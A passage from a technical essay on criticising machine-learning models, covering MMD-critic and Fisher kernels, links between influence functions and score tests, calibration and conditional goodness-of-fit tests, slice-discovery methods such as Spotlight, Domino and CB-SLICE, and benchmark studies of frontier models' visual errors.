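Model criticism would reveal errors that form a distinct minority within a predicted class. Suppose a filter marks 1,000 emails as spam, of which 940 are advertisements and 60 are genuine hotel confirmations. A small set of prototypes would probably contain only advertisements, and a hotel confirmation would appear among the criticism examples. Someone would still have to notice that it isn't spam, because an unusual advertisement could also appear there. The method would miss genuine emails that closely resemble advertisements. If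 the filter wrongly marked 600 hotel confirmations as spam, they would appear as prototypes instead. The analyst should therefore check the true labels of both the prototypes and the criticism examples.

Replacing the prototypes with data simulated from the model comes closest to model criticism in its original sense. The witness function then compares the model with the data directly, as in Lloyd and Ghahramani's experiments with generated digits.

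This comparison can reveal mode dropping, in which the model fails to produce some kinds of data, and mode collapse, in which it repeats a few kinds of output. *CADMA* (2026) gives image generators a separate score for each. The approach also works on a language model if the possible answers are few enough to count. *Sample What You Say* (2026) compares how often a model gives each answer with how often it should. If a model meant to imitate a fair coin answers "heads" 70% of the time, the witness function, taken as model minus target, is +0.2 for heads and −0.2 for tails. The paper uses the witness function with its sign reversed as a training signal, so that the model learns to give underused answers more often.

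Real criticism examples can show what is missing from a generator's output but, as with any plug-in check, they don't show why. An ordinary classifier doesn't generate inputs to compare with real ones. The analyst can simulate labels for real inputs and compare input-label pairs instead, but the criticism examples will then be pairs with surprising labels rather than surprising inputs.

### Do people find failures with them?

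Larger user studies have tested whether typical examples, or prototypes, help people judge a model. In *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025), 98 people without expertise assessed a model's classifications of characters in Kannada, an Indian script. Examples chosen to represent each class helped them identify the model's errors faster and more accurately than the usual explanation, which shows the training examples nearest to the input. *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested prototypes on an agent that drives a simulated racing car, comparing 25 people who saw prototypes with 25 who saw no explanation. The prototypes helped people anticipate the agent's failures but did not increase their overall confidence.

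These studies come much closer than the 2016 pilot to testing whether examples can explain a failure, because their participants had to judge a trained model. But they tested representative examples, not criticism examples. *SAMOSA* (2025), a method for choosing which data people should label, still cites the 2016 pilot as evidence for the value of criticism examples. It suggests that the atypical examples it selects might help people label data more accurately, but leaves testing this to future work.

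## Can attribution and criticism be combined?

The kernel determines what model criticism can detect, and the Fisher kernel comes directly from attribution. This kernel, which Tommi Jaakkola and David Haussler introduced in 1998, treats two examples as similar if fitting them would change a trained model's parameters in similar ways. Khanna and colleagues used it in 2018 to find the training examples responsible for a set of predictions.

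### Similarity by pull

The kernel has nearly the same form as the influence formula:

$$k(a, b) = g_a^{\top} F^{-1} g_b$$

As before, g_a and g_b are the gradients of the loss on two examples. F is the Fisher information matrix, the average of g g^⊤ over examples that the model generates. For a classifier, these are real inputs with labels drawn from the model's predicted probabilities. Multiplying by the inverse of F keeps parameters whose gradients are always large from dominating the result.

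This kind of similarity has little to do with appearance. In logistic regression, the gradient is the input multiplied by the prediction error. Two almost identical emails with opposite labels therefore pull in opposite directions and have a negative similarity. An email that the filter classifies correctly with near certainty pulls hardly at all, so it has almost no similarity to anything. (Khanna and colleagues write that gradients vanish on the decision boundary, but the error there is one half. They vanish far from the boundary, on the correct side.)

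The table shows the kernel applied to the straight line fitted to y = x². The model has two parameters, the line's height at x = 0 and its slope. Here it assumes scatter with a standard deviation of 1.

| x | Residual | Pull on height | Pull on slope | Fisher similarity to the point at x = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2 | 2 | −4 | −4 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 2 |
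| 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | −4 |

The last column shows the influence scores from the first section with their signs reversed. A positive similarity means that the training point helps the prediction at x = 0.

### Choosing examples for a set of predictions

Khanna and colleagues wanted a small set of training examples that jointly account for many predictions, such as all of a model's errors on a test set. Their method looks for training examples whose gradients, suitably weighted, add up to nearly the average gradient of those predictions. This is the same as minimising the MMD with the Fisher kernel. It adds one example at a time, always choosing the one that most increases

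$$J(S) = z_S^{\top} K_S^{-1} z_S$$

where z_S lists the average similarity of each chosen example to the test predictions, and K_S holds the similarities among the chosen examples. The inverse matrix discourages the method from choosing several examples that pull the same way. ProtoDash has a similar objective but doesn't allow negative weights.

Khanna and colleagues tried this on a small network that classified 99.2% of the MNIST test digits correctly. They took the 4s and 9s it got wrong, selected the 300 training images most responsible for those errors, and retrained the network without the top 50, 100, 200 or 300. Accuracy improved as they removed up to 200 images, then fell at 300. Removing random images generally made it worse. They also picked out 50 badly formed digits by hand from the 300, and removing those worked about as well as removing the method's top 100.

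The improvement is hard to interpret, because the images were chosen using errors on the same test set that was used to measure accuracy. The network had also misclassified only about 1.1% of the 4s and 9s, or roughly 22 images, so a few chance changes could matter. It would have been fairer to choose the images using one half of the test set and measure accuracy on the other.

Their spam experiment avoids this problem. They set aside 500 correctly labelled emails from a training set of 4,137 and flipped 20% of the other labels. They then used the method to find training emails responsible for errors on the 500, and simulated a person checking the emails in that order. This repaired more labels and gave higher accuracy on a separate test set than checking emails at random or by self-influence, which is an email's influence on its own loss. But although all the methods trained on the 500 clean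 emails, only the new one used errors on them to decide what to check. Its advantage may be due as much to its use of those errors as to the Fisher kernel.

### Are influence functions a special case?

Khanna and colleagues say that their method includes Koh and Liang's as a special case when there is one test prediction and the analyst selects one training example. This claim has several problems.

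To link the influence formula to the kernel, the proof must replace the Hessian H with products of gradients. It starts from the fact that the gradient of the average training loss is zero at the fitted parameters, then differentiates both sides of that equation. This step is invalid because the equation holds only at that one point. For example, the slope of x² is zero at x = 0, but its second derivative there is 2. If the step were valid, the Hessian would be zero and the influence formula would be meaningless. The printed result also makes H zero, because it sets H equal to a product of average gradients, all of which are zero.

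They also state the equivalence for the "practical" Fisher kernel, which leaves out F. This reduces the kernel to a plain dot product of gradients, which *W-Kernel and Its Principal Space for Frequentist Evaluation of Bayesian Estimators* (2023) describes as an empirical form of the neural tangent kernel, a tool for studying how networks train. The influence formula contains an inverse matrix, so the full kernel matches it better. Khanna and colleagues found that dropping F significantly affected their method's performance.

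Even with the right matrix, the two rankings differ. For one training example z and one test example t, the greedy objective is

$$J(\{z\}) = \frac{k(z,t)^2}{k(z,z)}$$

Squaring removes the sign, so an example that harms the prediction can score as high as one that helps. Dividing by k(z, z) removes the strength of the example's influence, leaving only how closely its direction matches the test example's. For the prediction at x = 0, the five points score 1.33, 2.67, 4, 2.67 and 1.33. The end points, which do the most harm, score lowest. An analyst who wants to know which examples to delete should therefore check the sign of k(z, t) for each selected example.

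### When the matrices disagree

The correct link between H and products of gradients depends on whether the model is right. For a model that gives an example probability p, the second derivative of its loss is

$$-\nabla^2 \log p = g g^{\top} - \frac{\nabla^2 p}{p}$$

If the model generated the data, the last term averages to zero, because probabilities add up to 1 whatever the parameters. The Hessian then equals the average of g g^⊤ over the data. Golden, Henley and colleagues (2016) explain in *Generalized Information Matrix Tests for Detecting Model Misspecification* that this equality holds in large samples when the model is correctly specified, and that a violation is evidence that it is not.

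Machine learning researchers often call the average of g g^⊤ over the real data the empirical Fisher. Despite the name, it is not an estimate of F, because it uses the real labels instead of labels drawn from the model. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019) show in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* that the two matrices agree at the minimum only if the model is correct and there is enough data relative to its flexibility. A large network can fit nearly every training example. The individual gradients, and therefore the empirical Fisher, are then almost zero, but the Hessian generally is not.

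Good accuracy does not mean that the matrices agree. In logistic regression examples from Kunstner and colleagues, misspecified models reached at least 85% accuracy even though their empirical Fisher was badly off, while a correct model reached 73%. F is safer and need not take more computation to estimate, since one can draw a single label from the model for each input. For logistic regression, and for linear regression with a fixed amount of scatter, F equals the Hessian exactly even when the model is wrong, so the influence score is −k(z, t). For most networks F only approximates the Hessian, and the approximation improves as the errors shrink.

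In 1982 the econometrician Halbert White turned the disagreement between the Hessian and the empirical Fisher into a test of misspecification, which can detect the fault in the straight line. With the scatter estimated from the data, the two agree on the height (0.36 for both) but not on the slope (0.71 and 0.87). The model assumes the same scatter everywhere, but the squared residuals are above average at the two ends, where the slope matters most. Five points are too few to rule out chance, but the test at least uses the slope values, which fitting did not force to match.

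The test is much harder to use on a network. A model with d parameters has d(d + 1)/2 separate entries to compare, or about 3.4 million for the network with 2,616 parameters that Koh and Liang studied. Golden and colleagues report that the test was unstable even in ordinary regression, and that for many years few people used it outside linear models. Their versions compare a few summaries of the matrices, and in simulations with logistic regression, the versions with fewer comparisons worked better.

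Agreement between the matrices does not prove a model right either. *Asymptotic Efficiency of Maximum Likelihood Estimators Under Misspecified Models* (2012) recounts White's own counterexample for a normal model. The matrices agree for any data with the same skewness and kurtosis as a normal distribution. A variable that takes only the values −√3, 0 and √3, with probabilities 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6, meets this condition.

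### Criticism with the Fisher kernel

Khanna and colleagues left criticism for future work, but a short derivation shows what it would look like with their kernel. The MMD compares the average gradient on data from the model with the average gradient on real data. For data from the model, the average is zero, again because probabilities always add up to 1. Only the real data's average gradient, ḡ, is left:

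$$\text{MMD}^2 = \bar g^{\top} F^{-1} \bar g = \frac{S}{n}$$

Here n is the number of real examples and S is the score statistic, which C. R. Rao proposed in 1948 for testing whether given parameter values fit a data set. The derivation also works for classifiers. When labels are drawn from the model, the average gradient is zero at every input, so the classifier does not have to generate inputs.

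Bergamin, Mattei and colleagues (2022) published nearly the same result in *Model-agnostic out-of-distribution detection using combined statistical tests*. They compared new data with the training data instead of with data from the model, but the average gradient on the training data is also zero at the optimum. They wanted to detect inputs from an unfamiliar source, not to explain a model's failures.

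For explanation, the witness function is more useful than the total:

$$f(x) = -\, g_x^{\top} F^{-1} \bar g$$

This is the influence score of x averaged over all the real examples, with F in place of H. If the real data are held out, a training example has a positive value when giving it more weight would raise the average held-out loss. In model criticism, a positive value means that the model already produces too much data of that kind. So with this kernel, attribution and criticism give the same ranking of training examples.

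The drawback is a large blind spot. On the training data, ḡ is zero at the optimum, so the MMD is zero too. With a penalty on large parameters, the MMD is not exactly zero, but it reflects only the penalty. In the table, the pulls on height and slope each add up to zero, so the test detects nothing wrong with the straight line. New measurements at the same five values of x would not help, because they would give the same residuals.

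Measurements at −1, 0 and 1 alone would produce a signal because all three lie below the line. The average pull on the height would be −1.33, and MMD² would be 1.78. But this would show only that the line should be lower, not that it should bend. The test detects only failures that adjusting the existing parameters could reduce. These include overfitting, unfinished training and a change in the source of the data, all of which matter for large networks. In an overfitted spam filter, for example, the average gradient can be near zero on the training emails and large on new ones.

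A Gaussian kernel does not have this restriction. *Composite Goodness-of-fit Tests with Kernels* (2021) explains the MMD in terms of "tilting" a model, which means multiplying its probabilities by exp(γf(x)) for some function f and rescaling them to sum to 1. A nonzero MMD means some small tilt in a direction the kernel allows would fit the data better. *Computationally efficient goodness-of-fit tests through kernelized Stein discrepancy* (2025) likewise treats kernel tests as score tests with a very large family of directions, and Rao's test as the case with only a few. The Fisher kernel allows only the directions in which the model's parameters can move it.

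To find a misspecified form, the critic has to add a direction from outside the model, which someone or something has to suggest. For the straight line, x² is enough. The residuals average 2.8 when multiplied by x², but zero when multiplied by x or a constant.

Bergamin and colleagues' experiments give some idea of how the score statistic performs on neural networks. They trained generative models on one collection of images and tested whether the statistic was higher for single images from a second collection. The results are the probability that a random image from the second collection scores higher than a random image from the first, so a statistic that couldn't distinguish them would get 0.5.

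| Familiar and unfamiliar images | Score statistic, range over five models |
|---|---|
| Clothing and handwritten digits | 0.87 to 0.96 |
| Photographs of objects and of house numbers | 0.64 to 0.79 |
| Photographs of objects and of other objects | 0.53 to 0.58 |

Using low likelihood to detect unfamiliar images did far worse than chance on the first two tasks, because the models gave them higher likelihoods than familiar ones. But the score statistic was nearly useless on the third task, where the image collections were most alike. The matrix F was too large to compute in full, so the researchers used only its diagonal, which they thought might explain the weaker results for models of natural images.

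They also paired the score statistic with a typicality test, which asks whether the likelihood of new data is unusually high or low. Each test can detect cases the other misses. Suppose a model correctly describes data as normally distributed in many dimensions, centred on zero. The score statistic misses a point at zero because its gradient is zero, but the typicality test detects it because its likelihood is far higher than that of any ordinary point. If new points have only positive coordinates, the typicality test misses them because their likelihoods are typical, but the score statistic can detect them because their gradients share a direction. Combining the tests usually helped on the clothing images, though on photographs the better single test sometimes outperformed the combination.

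### Influence as a warning sign

Statisticians were using influence to look for faults in models long before the Fisher kernel. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, trace influence functions partly to R. Dennis Cook's 1977 paper on influential observations in linear regression. Cook's distance measures how far all the fitted values move when one observation is deleted:

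$$D_i = \frac{r_i^2}{d\, s^2} \cdot \frac{h_i}{(1-h_i)^2}$$

The first factor depends on the residual r_i, the number of parameters d and the estimated variance of the scatter s². The second depends on the leverage h_i, which is how strongly the fitted value at a point responds to the measurement there. A point therefore has a large distance only if it fits poorly and also has enough leverage to affect the line. For the straight line, the distances are 1.61, 0.07, 0.13, 0.07 and 1.61. A common rule of thumb is to examine any point above 1, which here means the two end points. This is good advice only if the analyst then looks at the curve instead of deleting the points.

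A newer diagnostic comes from leave-one-out cross-validation, which estimates how well a model would predict each observation if it had not been fitted to it. *Practical Bayesian model evaluation using leave-one-out cross-validation and WAIC* (Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry, 2015) introduced a way to do this without refitting a Bayesian model. The method weights each parameter draw θ from the full posterior by 1/p(y_i | θ), so draws that make observation i unlikely count for more. If the observation is very influential, a few draws get nearly all the weight. The method then fits a Pareto distribution to the largest weights. The distribution's shape parameter k describes how heavy their tail is, with the share of weights above a large value t falling roughly as t^(−1/k).

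Stan's *loo glossary* recommends k as a measure of influence and warns that very high values often indicate misspecification, outliers or mistakes in data processing. When k exceeds 0.7, the glossary suggests comparing the model's effective number of parameters with the actual number. If the effective number is much lower, the model is probably misspecified, and a posterior predictive check will probably show this too. But a high k can also be harmless. *A quick note what I infer from p_loo and Pareto k values*, from Stan's discussion forum, describes a model with a weak prior and groups of only one or a few people. Each person is highly influential because there is little other information about their group.

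A low k does not show that the model fits, either. In the fish example, k, calculated from the exact tail of the weights, is 0.1 for the visitors who caught nothing and 0.25 for the one who caught five. Every visitor's k is well below 0.7, yet the Poisson model clearly fails on the number of zeros. The problem lies in five observations that are unremarkable individually, so a diagnostic that examines them one at a time will miss it.

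### Influence without a Hessian

The same posterior draws can also provide attribution scores. Kreer and colleagues define the Bayesian influence of a training example z on a test example t as

$$\text{BIF}(z, t) = -\,\text{Cov}_{\theta}\big(\ell_z(\theta),\ \ell_t(\theta)\big)$$

where ℓ_z(θ) and ℓ_t(θ) are the losses on the two examples, and the covariance is over draws of θ from the posterior. If the two losses tend to rise and fall together, parameters that suit z also suit t, so z is helpful and the score is negative. The formula gives the exact rate at which the average test loss changes as z gets more weight, and needs no Hessian. It is also the first-order version of the reweighting in leave-one-out cross-validation, where removing z multiplies the weight of each draw by exp(ℓ_z(θ)).

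For the straight line with a flat prior, the scores for the prediction at x = 0 are 0.78, −0.42, −0.82, −0.42 and 0.78. They are close to one fifth of the classical scores, as expected, because Kreer and colleagues weight the total loss over the five points instead of the average loss.

Training a network does not produce a posterior, so Kreer and colleagues sample parameters near the trained ones, using gradient descent with added noise and a penalty for moving too far away. They tested the scores by retraining an image classifier on random subsets of its data. The scores predicted the results about as well as EK-FAC, the approximate influence function, but took about five times as long to compute. On the largest language models they timed, their method was about 100 times faster than EK-FAC. It was less accurate than EK-FAC on a small fine-tuned language model, and they blame the difficulty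 of sampling for this.

Researchers have begun to use these scores for more than attribution. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) uses them to detect anomalies. *The Loss Kernel* (Adam, Furman and Hoogland, 2025) drops the minus sign and uses the covariance to measure similarity between any two inputs, much like the Fisher kernel. In a small network trained on both modular addition and modular division, covariances were close to zero between inputs from different tasks and much larger between inputs from the same task. In an image classifier, the images with the most strongly correlated losses often shared a texture, shape or layout, such as that of a cluttered room.

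An analyst could use the loss kernel in MMD-critic to look for inputs that the model handles differently from the rest. But random changes to the parameters of a straight line only produce other straight lines, so a kernel built from those changes is no better than the Fisher kernel at revealing the missing x² term.

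## How can a classifier be criticised?

A spam filter estimates the probability that an email is spam, but not how probable the email itself is. Like any classifier, it models the labels given the inputs, so a critic can check only its conditional predictions.

In a plug-in check of a classifier, the analyst keeps the real inputs, draws replicated labels from the predicted probabilities and compares them with the real labels. The test statistic has to use the labels, because a statistic that uses only the inputs has the same value in every replicated data set. The analyst can compute the p-value from the replicated data sets, as in Lloyd and Ghahramani's regression tests, so a permutation test is unnecessary.

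Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 patients a 0.7 probability of recovering within a month. Half the patients are young and half are old, and 450 of the young and 250 of the old recover. The model passes a check on the total number of recoveries, because 700 is exactly the average in the replicated data. But it fails a check on the old patients alone. The replicated data sets have about 350 recoveries in that group, with a standard deviation of about 10, so the real figure is almost ten standard deviations below the average.

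### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities agree with observed frequencies. Widmann, Zachariah and Lindsten (2022), in *Calibration tests beyond classification*, give the example of a weather forecaster, whose forecasts of 60% are calibrated if it rains on 60% of the days that get one. In general, the condition is

$$\Pr\left[\,Y = c \mid p(X)\,\right] = p_c(X) \quad \text{for every class } c$$

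where X is an input, Y is its true label and p_c(X) is the probability that the model gives to class c. The left side is the frequency of class c among all inputs that receive the same prediction. All 1,000 patients receive a prediction of 0.7, and 70% of them recover, so the model is perfectly calibrated. Yet the true rate is 0.9 in one group and 0.5 in the other, and the model is wrong about both.

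As Widmann and colleagues point out, a model that gives every input the overall frequency of each class is always calibrated but of little use. To rule out such models, the calibration condition would need X in place of p(X) on its left side, so that the predicted probabilities have to be right for each kind of input. Accuracy does not guarantee calibration, since a network can usually be right and still be too confident.

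Many studies of neural networks check only whether the most probable class is correct as often as the model predicts. *Calibration tests in multi-class classification* (Widmann, Lindsten and Zachariah, 2019) illustrates the limits of this check with a model that grades tumours from 1 to 4. The predictions (0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.1, 0.1, 0.3) both give grade 1 a probability of 0.5, so the check treats them alike. But the second gives a 40% chance of a grade 3 or 4 tumour, twice that of the first, which could change a patient's treatment.

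The usual measure, the expected calibration error, sorts predictions into bins and averages the gaps between predicted probability and observed frequency. With many classes, most bins are nearly empty, so chance alone creates gaps. In the 2019 paper's simulations, the measure was high even for calibrated models, and the problem grew with the number of classes.

### Comparing predictions or comparing inputs

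Kernel tests need no bins and no list of groups. Take a model with two classes, let y_i be 1 if patient i recovers and 0 otherwise, and let p_i be the predicted probability of recovery. Suppose the kernel treats two cases as similar if their inputs are similar and their labels are the same. After averaging over all the labels that the model might have drawn, the squared MMD between the real cases and the drawn ones is

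$$\text{MMD}^2 = \frac{2}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i, x_j)\,(y_i - p_i)(y_j - p_j)$$

Each bracket is a residual. If the model is right, the products for different patients cancel out on average. If similar patients tend to have residuals of the same sign, the products add up. The witness function for recovery is

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i k(x, x_i)\,(p_i - y_i)$$

which is just the residuals with their signs reversed, smoothed over similar inputs. In the example, it is positive among the old patients, where the model predicts too many recoveries, and negative among the young ones. The test therefore does automatically what someone does by eye when looking for a bend in the residuals of a straight line.

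The 2019 calibration test uses nearly the same formula, but its kernel compares the predictions p_i and p_j instead of the inputs. This difference determines which failures the test can find. The table gives the expected value of the formula for different patients, using a kernel that equals 1 when two patients match and 0 otherwise.

| Predictions for young and old patients | True rates | Kernel compares predictions | Kernel compares inputs |
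|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.7 | 0.9 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.9 and 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Both kernels detect the overconfident model in the second row. Only the kernel that compares inputs detects the model that predicts 0.7 for every patient, because a kernel that compares predictions treats all the patients as alike, and their residuals cancel.

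The calibration test works well for its intended purpose. The 2019 paper simulated 10,000 sets of 250 predictions over ten classes from each of three models, one calibrated and two uncalibrated. The kernel test with large-sample p-values rejected the calibrated model at about the chosen rate and had high power against the uncalibrated ones. An established test based on the binned error rejected the calibrated model too often. Widmann and colleagues also derived limits on the p-value that hold for any amount of data, but these were so loose that tests using them had little power.

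Their later paper extends the approach to any kind of output by comparing predictions paired with real outcomes to the same predictions paired with outcomes drawn from them. One of its examples is a straight line fitted to 100 points. On 50 new points, the share of outcomes below each predicted quantile looked about right, but the kernel test rejected the hypothesis that the model was calibrated.

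Jitkrittum, Kanagawa and Schölkopf (2020), in *Testing Goodness of Fit of Conditional Density Models with Kernels*, test the stricter condition, in which predictions must be right at each input. Their method does not need simulated data. It relies on an equation, known as Stein's identity, that holds for any well-behaved function f if y comes from the model:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\, f(y)\,\frac{\partial}{\partial y}\log p(y \mid x) + f'(y)\,\right] = 0$$

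For a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1, the derivative of log p is μ − y. Setting f to 1 then requires the residuals to average zero, and setting f to y − μ requires their squares to average 1. The test uses one kernel to supply a large family of such functions and another to compare inputs, so it can detect a violation that affects only some inputs.

One version of the test combines the evidence from all inputs, while the other looks for a few inputs where the misfit is easiest to detect. In simulations, searching for a few inputs worked better when a model predicted the wrong amount of scatter near a single point. Combining all the evidence worked better for a straight-line model of slightly curved data, where the misfit was spread out.

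Jitkrittum and colleagues also trained a network on five million New York taxi trips to predict where a passenger would get out, given where the trip began. They scored the misfit at two starting points, using 12,000 held-out trips. The score was higher at the starting point where the real destinations visibly did not follow the clusters the network predicted. This is a useful check on the score, but they picked both places by hand, so it does not show that the search would find the worst places.

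Their method requires continuous outputs, because it is impossible to differentiate with respect to a discrete label such as "spam". They suggest a version for classifiers that uses differences between labels, but did not build it. The residual formula above already makes the comparison for a classifier, given a good kernel for the inputs.

### Searching for slices

Good kernels are hard to find for photographs, since two pictures of the same animal may share few pixels. Slice discovery avoids this problem by measuring similarity with a network's features. It searches for slices, which are groups of inputs that have something in common and on which the model's error rate differs from its average.

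Spotlight, which d'Eon and colleagues introduced in *The Spotlight* (2022), takes the features from the last hidden layer of the model under study. It then looks for a region of this space where the average loss is as high as possible:

$$\max_{c,\,\tau}\ \frac{\sum_i w_i\,\ell_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \tau\,\lVert h_i - c\rVert^2\right)$$

Here h_i holds the features of input i and ℓ_i is its loss. The centre c sets the spotlight's position and the number τ sets its width. A minimum on the total weight stops the spotlight from shrinking to a single high-loss example. After finding one region, the method reduces the weight of the examples in it and searches again. The output is a set of examples, and a person has to work out what they share.

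Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, added descriptions. Domino takes its features from CLIP, a separate network that places images and text in a common space. It then fits a mixture model, which divides the inputs into overlapping clusters, by maximising

$$\sum_i \log \sum_j P(S_j)\; P(z_i \mid S_j)\; P(y_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}\; P(\hat y_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}$$

where S_j is a slice, z_i is the CLIP representation of an input, y_i is its true label and ŷ_i is the model's prediction. With γ at zero, this would be ordinary clustering by appearance. A larger γ favours slices whose members also share a true label and a prediction, such as cats that the model takes for dogs. Finally, Domino subtracts the average representation of the class from that of the slice and looks for phrases that lie in the remaining direction. In tests on 1,235 known slices, it identified 36%, which was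 12 percentage points better than earlier methods, and it produced the exact name of the slice in 35% of cases.

A model can have a high error rate on a group even if it fits that group well. Suppose that a doctor uses the model of 1,000 patients to predict recovery for everyone. The predictions are wrong for 10% of the young patients and 50% of the old ones, so slice discovery would report the old patients. But a model with the correct probabilities, 0.9 and 0.5, could do no better using age alone, so slice discovery would report the same slice. It would not report the young patients, even though the original model's probability for them is just as far from the truth. Spotlight and Domino show where a model makes errors, whereas a conditional test shows where its probabilities are wrong. An analyst who finds a slice should compare its predicted probabilities with the observed frequencies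 before concluding that the model could do better.

Slices with high error rates can also arise by chance. If a model is wrong on 10% of inputs, a random group of 20 has about a 1% chance of containing six or more errors, at least three times the average rate. A search through 1,000 unrelated groups of this size would find about eleven such groups. Bruce Hill's warning about freely chosen statistics applies here too, so the analyst should find the slice in one set of inputs and measure its error rate in another.

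### Known slices and human users

Most evaluations plant slices in a data set and see whether a method recovers them. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Models*, did this with artificial images, which let them control how many weaknesses a model had and what defined each one. Both factors affected how well the methods worked. They also introduced PlaneSpot, which first reduces the features to two dimensions, and found that it often did better than existing methods. Their experiments on real photographs supported the findings.

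In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) compared several methods on four image data sets. Each data set has two known slices, such as landbirds photographed over water and waterbirds over land. For each known slice, they took the best-matching discovered slice and counted how many of its ten most typical members belonged to the known slice. The table gives each method's average percentage. All the methods were applied to the same kind of model.

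| Data set and known slices | Spotlight | K-means | GEORGE | HiBug2 | Domino | CB-SLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: birds on the "wrong" background | 5 | 11 | 22 | 20 | 72 | 78 |
| CelebA: blond men, women with heavy make-up | 0 | 17 | 49 | 55 | 63 | 92 |
| MetaShift: cats outdoors, dogs indoors | 20 | 21 | 83 | 60 | 70 | 82 |
| MNIST-Sum: two rare pairs of digits | 5 | 5 | 17 | 50 | 44 | 95 |

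K-means is plain clustering, GEORGE clusters the model's features within each class, and HiBug2 tags images and looks for combinations of tags on which the model does badly. Spotlight did no better than K-means. Konforti and colleagues suggest that high loss alone does not separate one kind of failure from another.

CB-SLICE leads partly because it clusters only the inputs that the model got wrong. The known slices are rare in the data but much more common among the errors, so even a small random sample of errors would contain many of their members. Konforti and colleagues also think this focus probably helped. Running K-means on the errors alone would show how much of the lead comes from the rest of the method.

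The ten most typical members of a slice can also make it look better than it is. On Waterbirds, 72% of the ten most typical images in Domino's slice belonged to the known slice, but only 17% of the whole discovered slice did, compared with 70% for CB-SLICE. On an ordinary network, where CB-SLICE does not work, Domino's figures were 53% and 5%. Someone who judged the slice by those ten images and then collected more data to repair it would be repairing something else. All these scores are also for the best match among up to 20 discovered slices, chosen using the right answer, which a real user does not have.

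Criticism should ultimately lead people to correct conclusions. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed 15 people 40 slices and asked them to suggest where an object detection model did badly. The slices from two discovery methods, Domino and PlaneSpot, helped somewhat more than a naive baseline, but participants had trouble turning a set of images into a hypothesis, partly because the same pictures fit many descriptions. Ten dogs on a sunny lawn could mean that the model fails on dogs outdoors, on bright light or on green backgrounds, and only further images would distinguish these.

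### Slices described in words

A written description spares the user from guessing, but it can be wrong. Domino's descriptions come from CLIP, not from the model under study. Konforti and colleagues give an example in which a model classifies photographs of celebrities from the CelebA dataset as male or female. For one group of misclassified women, Domino attributed the errors to "man", and another method, Bias-to-Text, attributed them to "native". Neither description would help to repair the model, and "native" could lead someone to look for an ethnic bias that may not exist.

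CB-SLICE takes its descriptions from the model itself, which has to be a concept bottleneck model. Such a model first predicts a list of concepts that people can understand, such as "medium size" or "lake", and then predicts the label from those concepts alone. The method has three steps:

1. It changes each predicted concept in turn and measures how much the label probabilities move, then keeps the concepts with the most effect on misclassified inputs.
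2. It clusters the misclassified inputs by their scores on these concepts, favouring clusters whose members share the same true concepts and the same predicted ones.
3. It describes each cluster by the concepts that, if changed, would be most likely to move its members to another cluster.

The method can find quite specific errors. In MNIST-Sum, where a model adds two handwritten digits, it found a slice nobody had planted, in which the model read a 3 on the right as a 2 and answered 5 instead of 6. In Waterbirds, it found landbirds that the model classified as waterbirds after wrongly predicting "medium size". About 94% of the birds labelled "medium size" in the data were waterbirds. The background alone does not explain these errors, because the model classified about 80% of landbirds over water correctly.

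Few models in use are concept bottleneck models, which limits this method. Training one requires labels for every concept, and if the list of concepts omits the one that matters, no description can include it. Konforti and colleagues note that researchers can build such a model on top of an existing network. The method would then explain the combined model's errors, which may differ from the original network's.

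*GH-ESD* (2025) covers object detection, where a model has to find each object in a picture and its errors may depend on what is next to the object. The method generates hypotheses about where the model fails, then tests them statistically to guard against slices that look bad only by chance. It comes with its own benchmark because earlier ones, such as Waterbirds, mainly test whether a model can classify whole images despite simple misleading cues.

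### The remaining errors of frontier models

For the strongest current models, researchers mostly define the groups in advance. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They first assembled 500 trial questions from failures shared on social media, public lists of failures and elementary-level reasoning exams. Their broad categories mixed several skills in one question, so they switched to 23 narrow ones and designed each new question to test a single skill. The final set covers 20 of these categories.

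The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single attempt. They averaged 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated attempts and close variants of a question. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and letting models reason for longer helped far less with visual perception than with text and symbols.

Fixed categories avoid the problem of chance slices, but they can't reveal a weakness that has no category. The 73% is a share of errors, not an error rate, so it depends on how many questions involve pictures. Kelly and colleagues also kept a question only if at least one of five earlier models had failed it at least once in four attempts and the failure would strike people as absurd. The result therefore describes the mistakes that remain on questions of this kind, which may differ from the mistakes in everyday use.

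*HumanSightBench* (2026) divides visual errors more finely, with 2,876 items covering 21 visual abilities. Counting was the weakest, with accuracy between 4.6% and 27.5% across models. Before GPT-6-Astra was added, all eight models tested failed the same 16% of items, including 62% of the counting items, in each of three runs. Shared failures are unlikely to come from one company's training data. They might come from something common to the models' design or from mistakes in the answer key, so someone should check those items first. Better models also did not improve evenly across abilities. GPT-6-Astra came first outright in 11 but was behind Qwen-3.8-Max on colour perception.

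*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorts errors by what went wrong in the answer instead of by the type of question. On picture questions that call for intuition, 53% of failures involved something visible, such as the direction a person was facing. Another 41% involved something the model had to infer, such as a person's motive or an object behind an obstacle, and only 5% were errors of logic. Sorting errors this way comes closer to a diagnosis than a slice of the data does, because it separates a model that misses a visual cue from one that detects the cue and draws the wrong conclusion, but it does not explain why the model missed the cue.

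### From a slice to a cause

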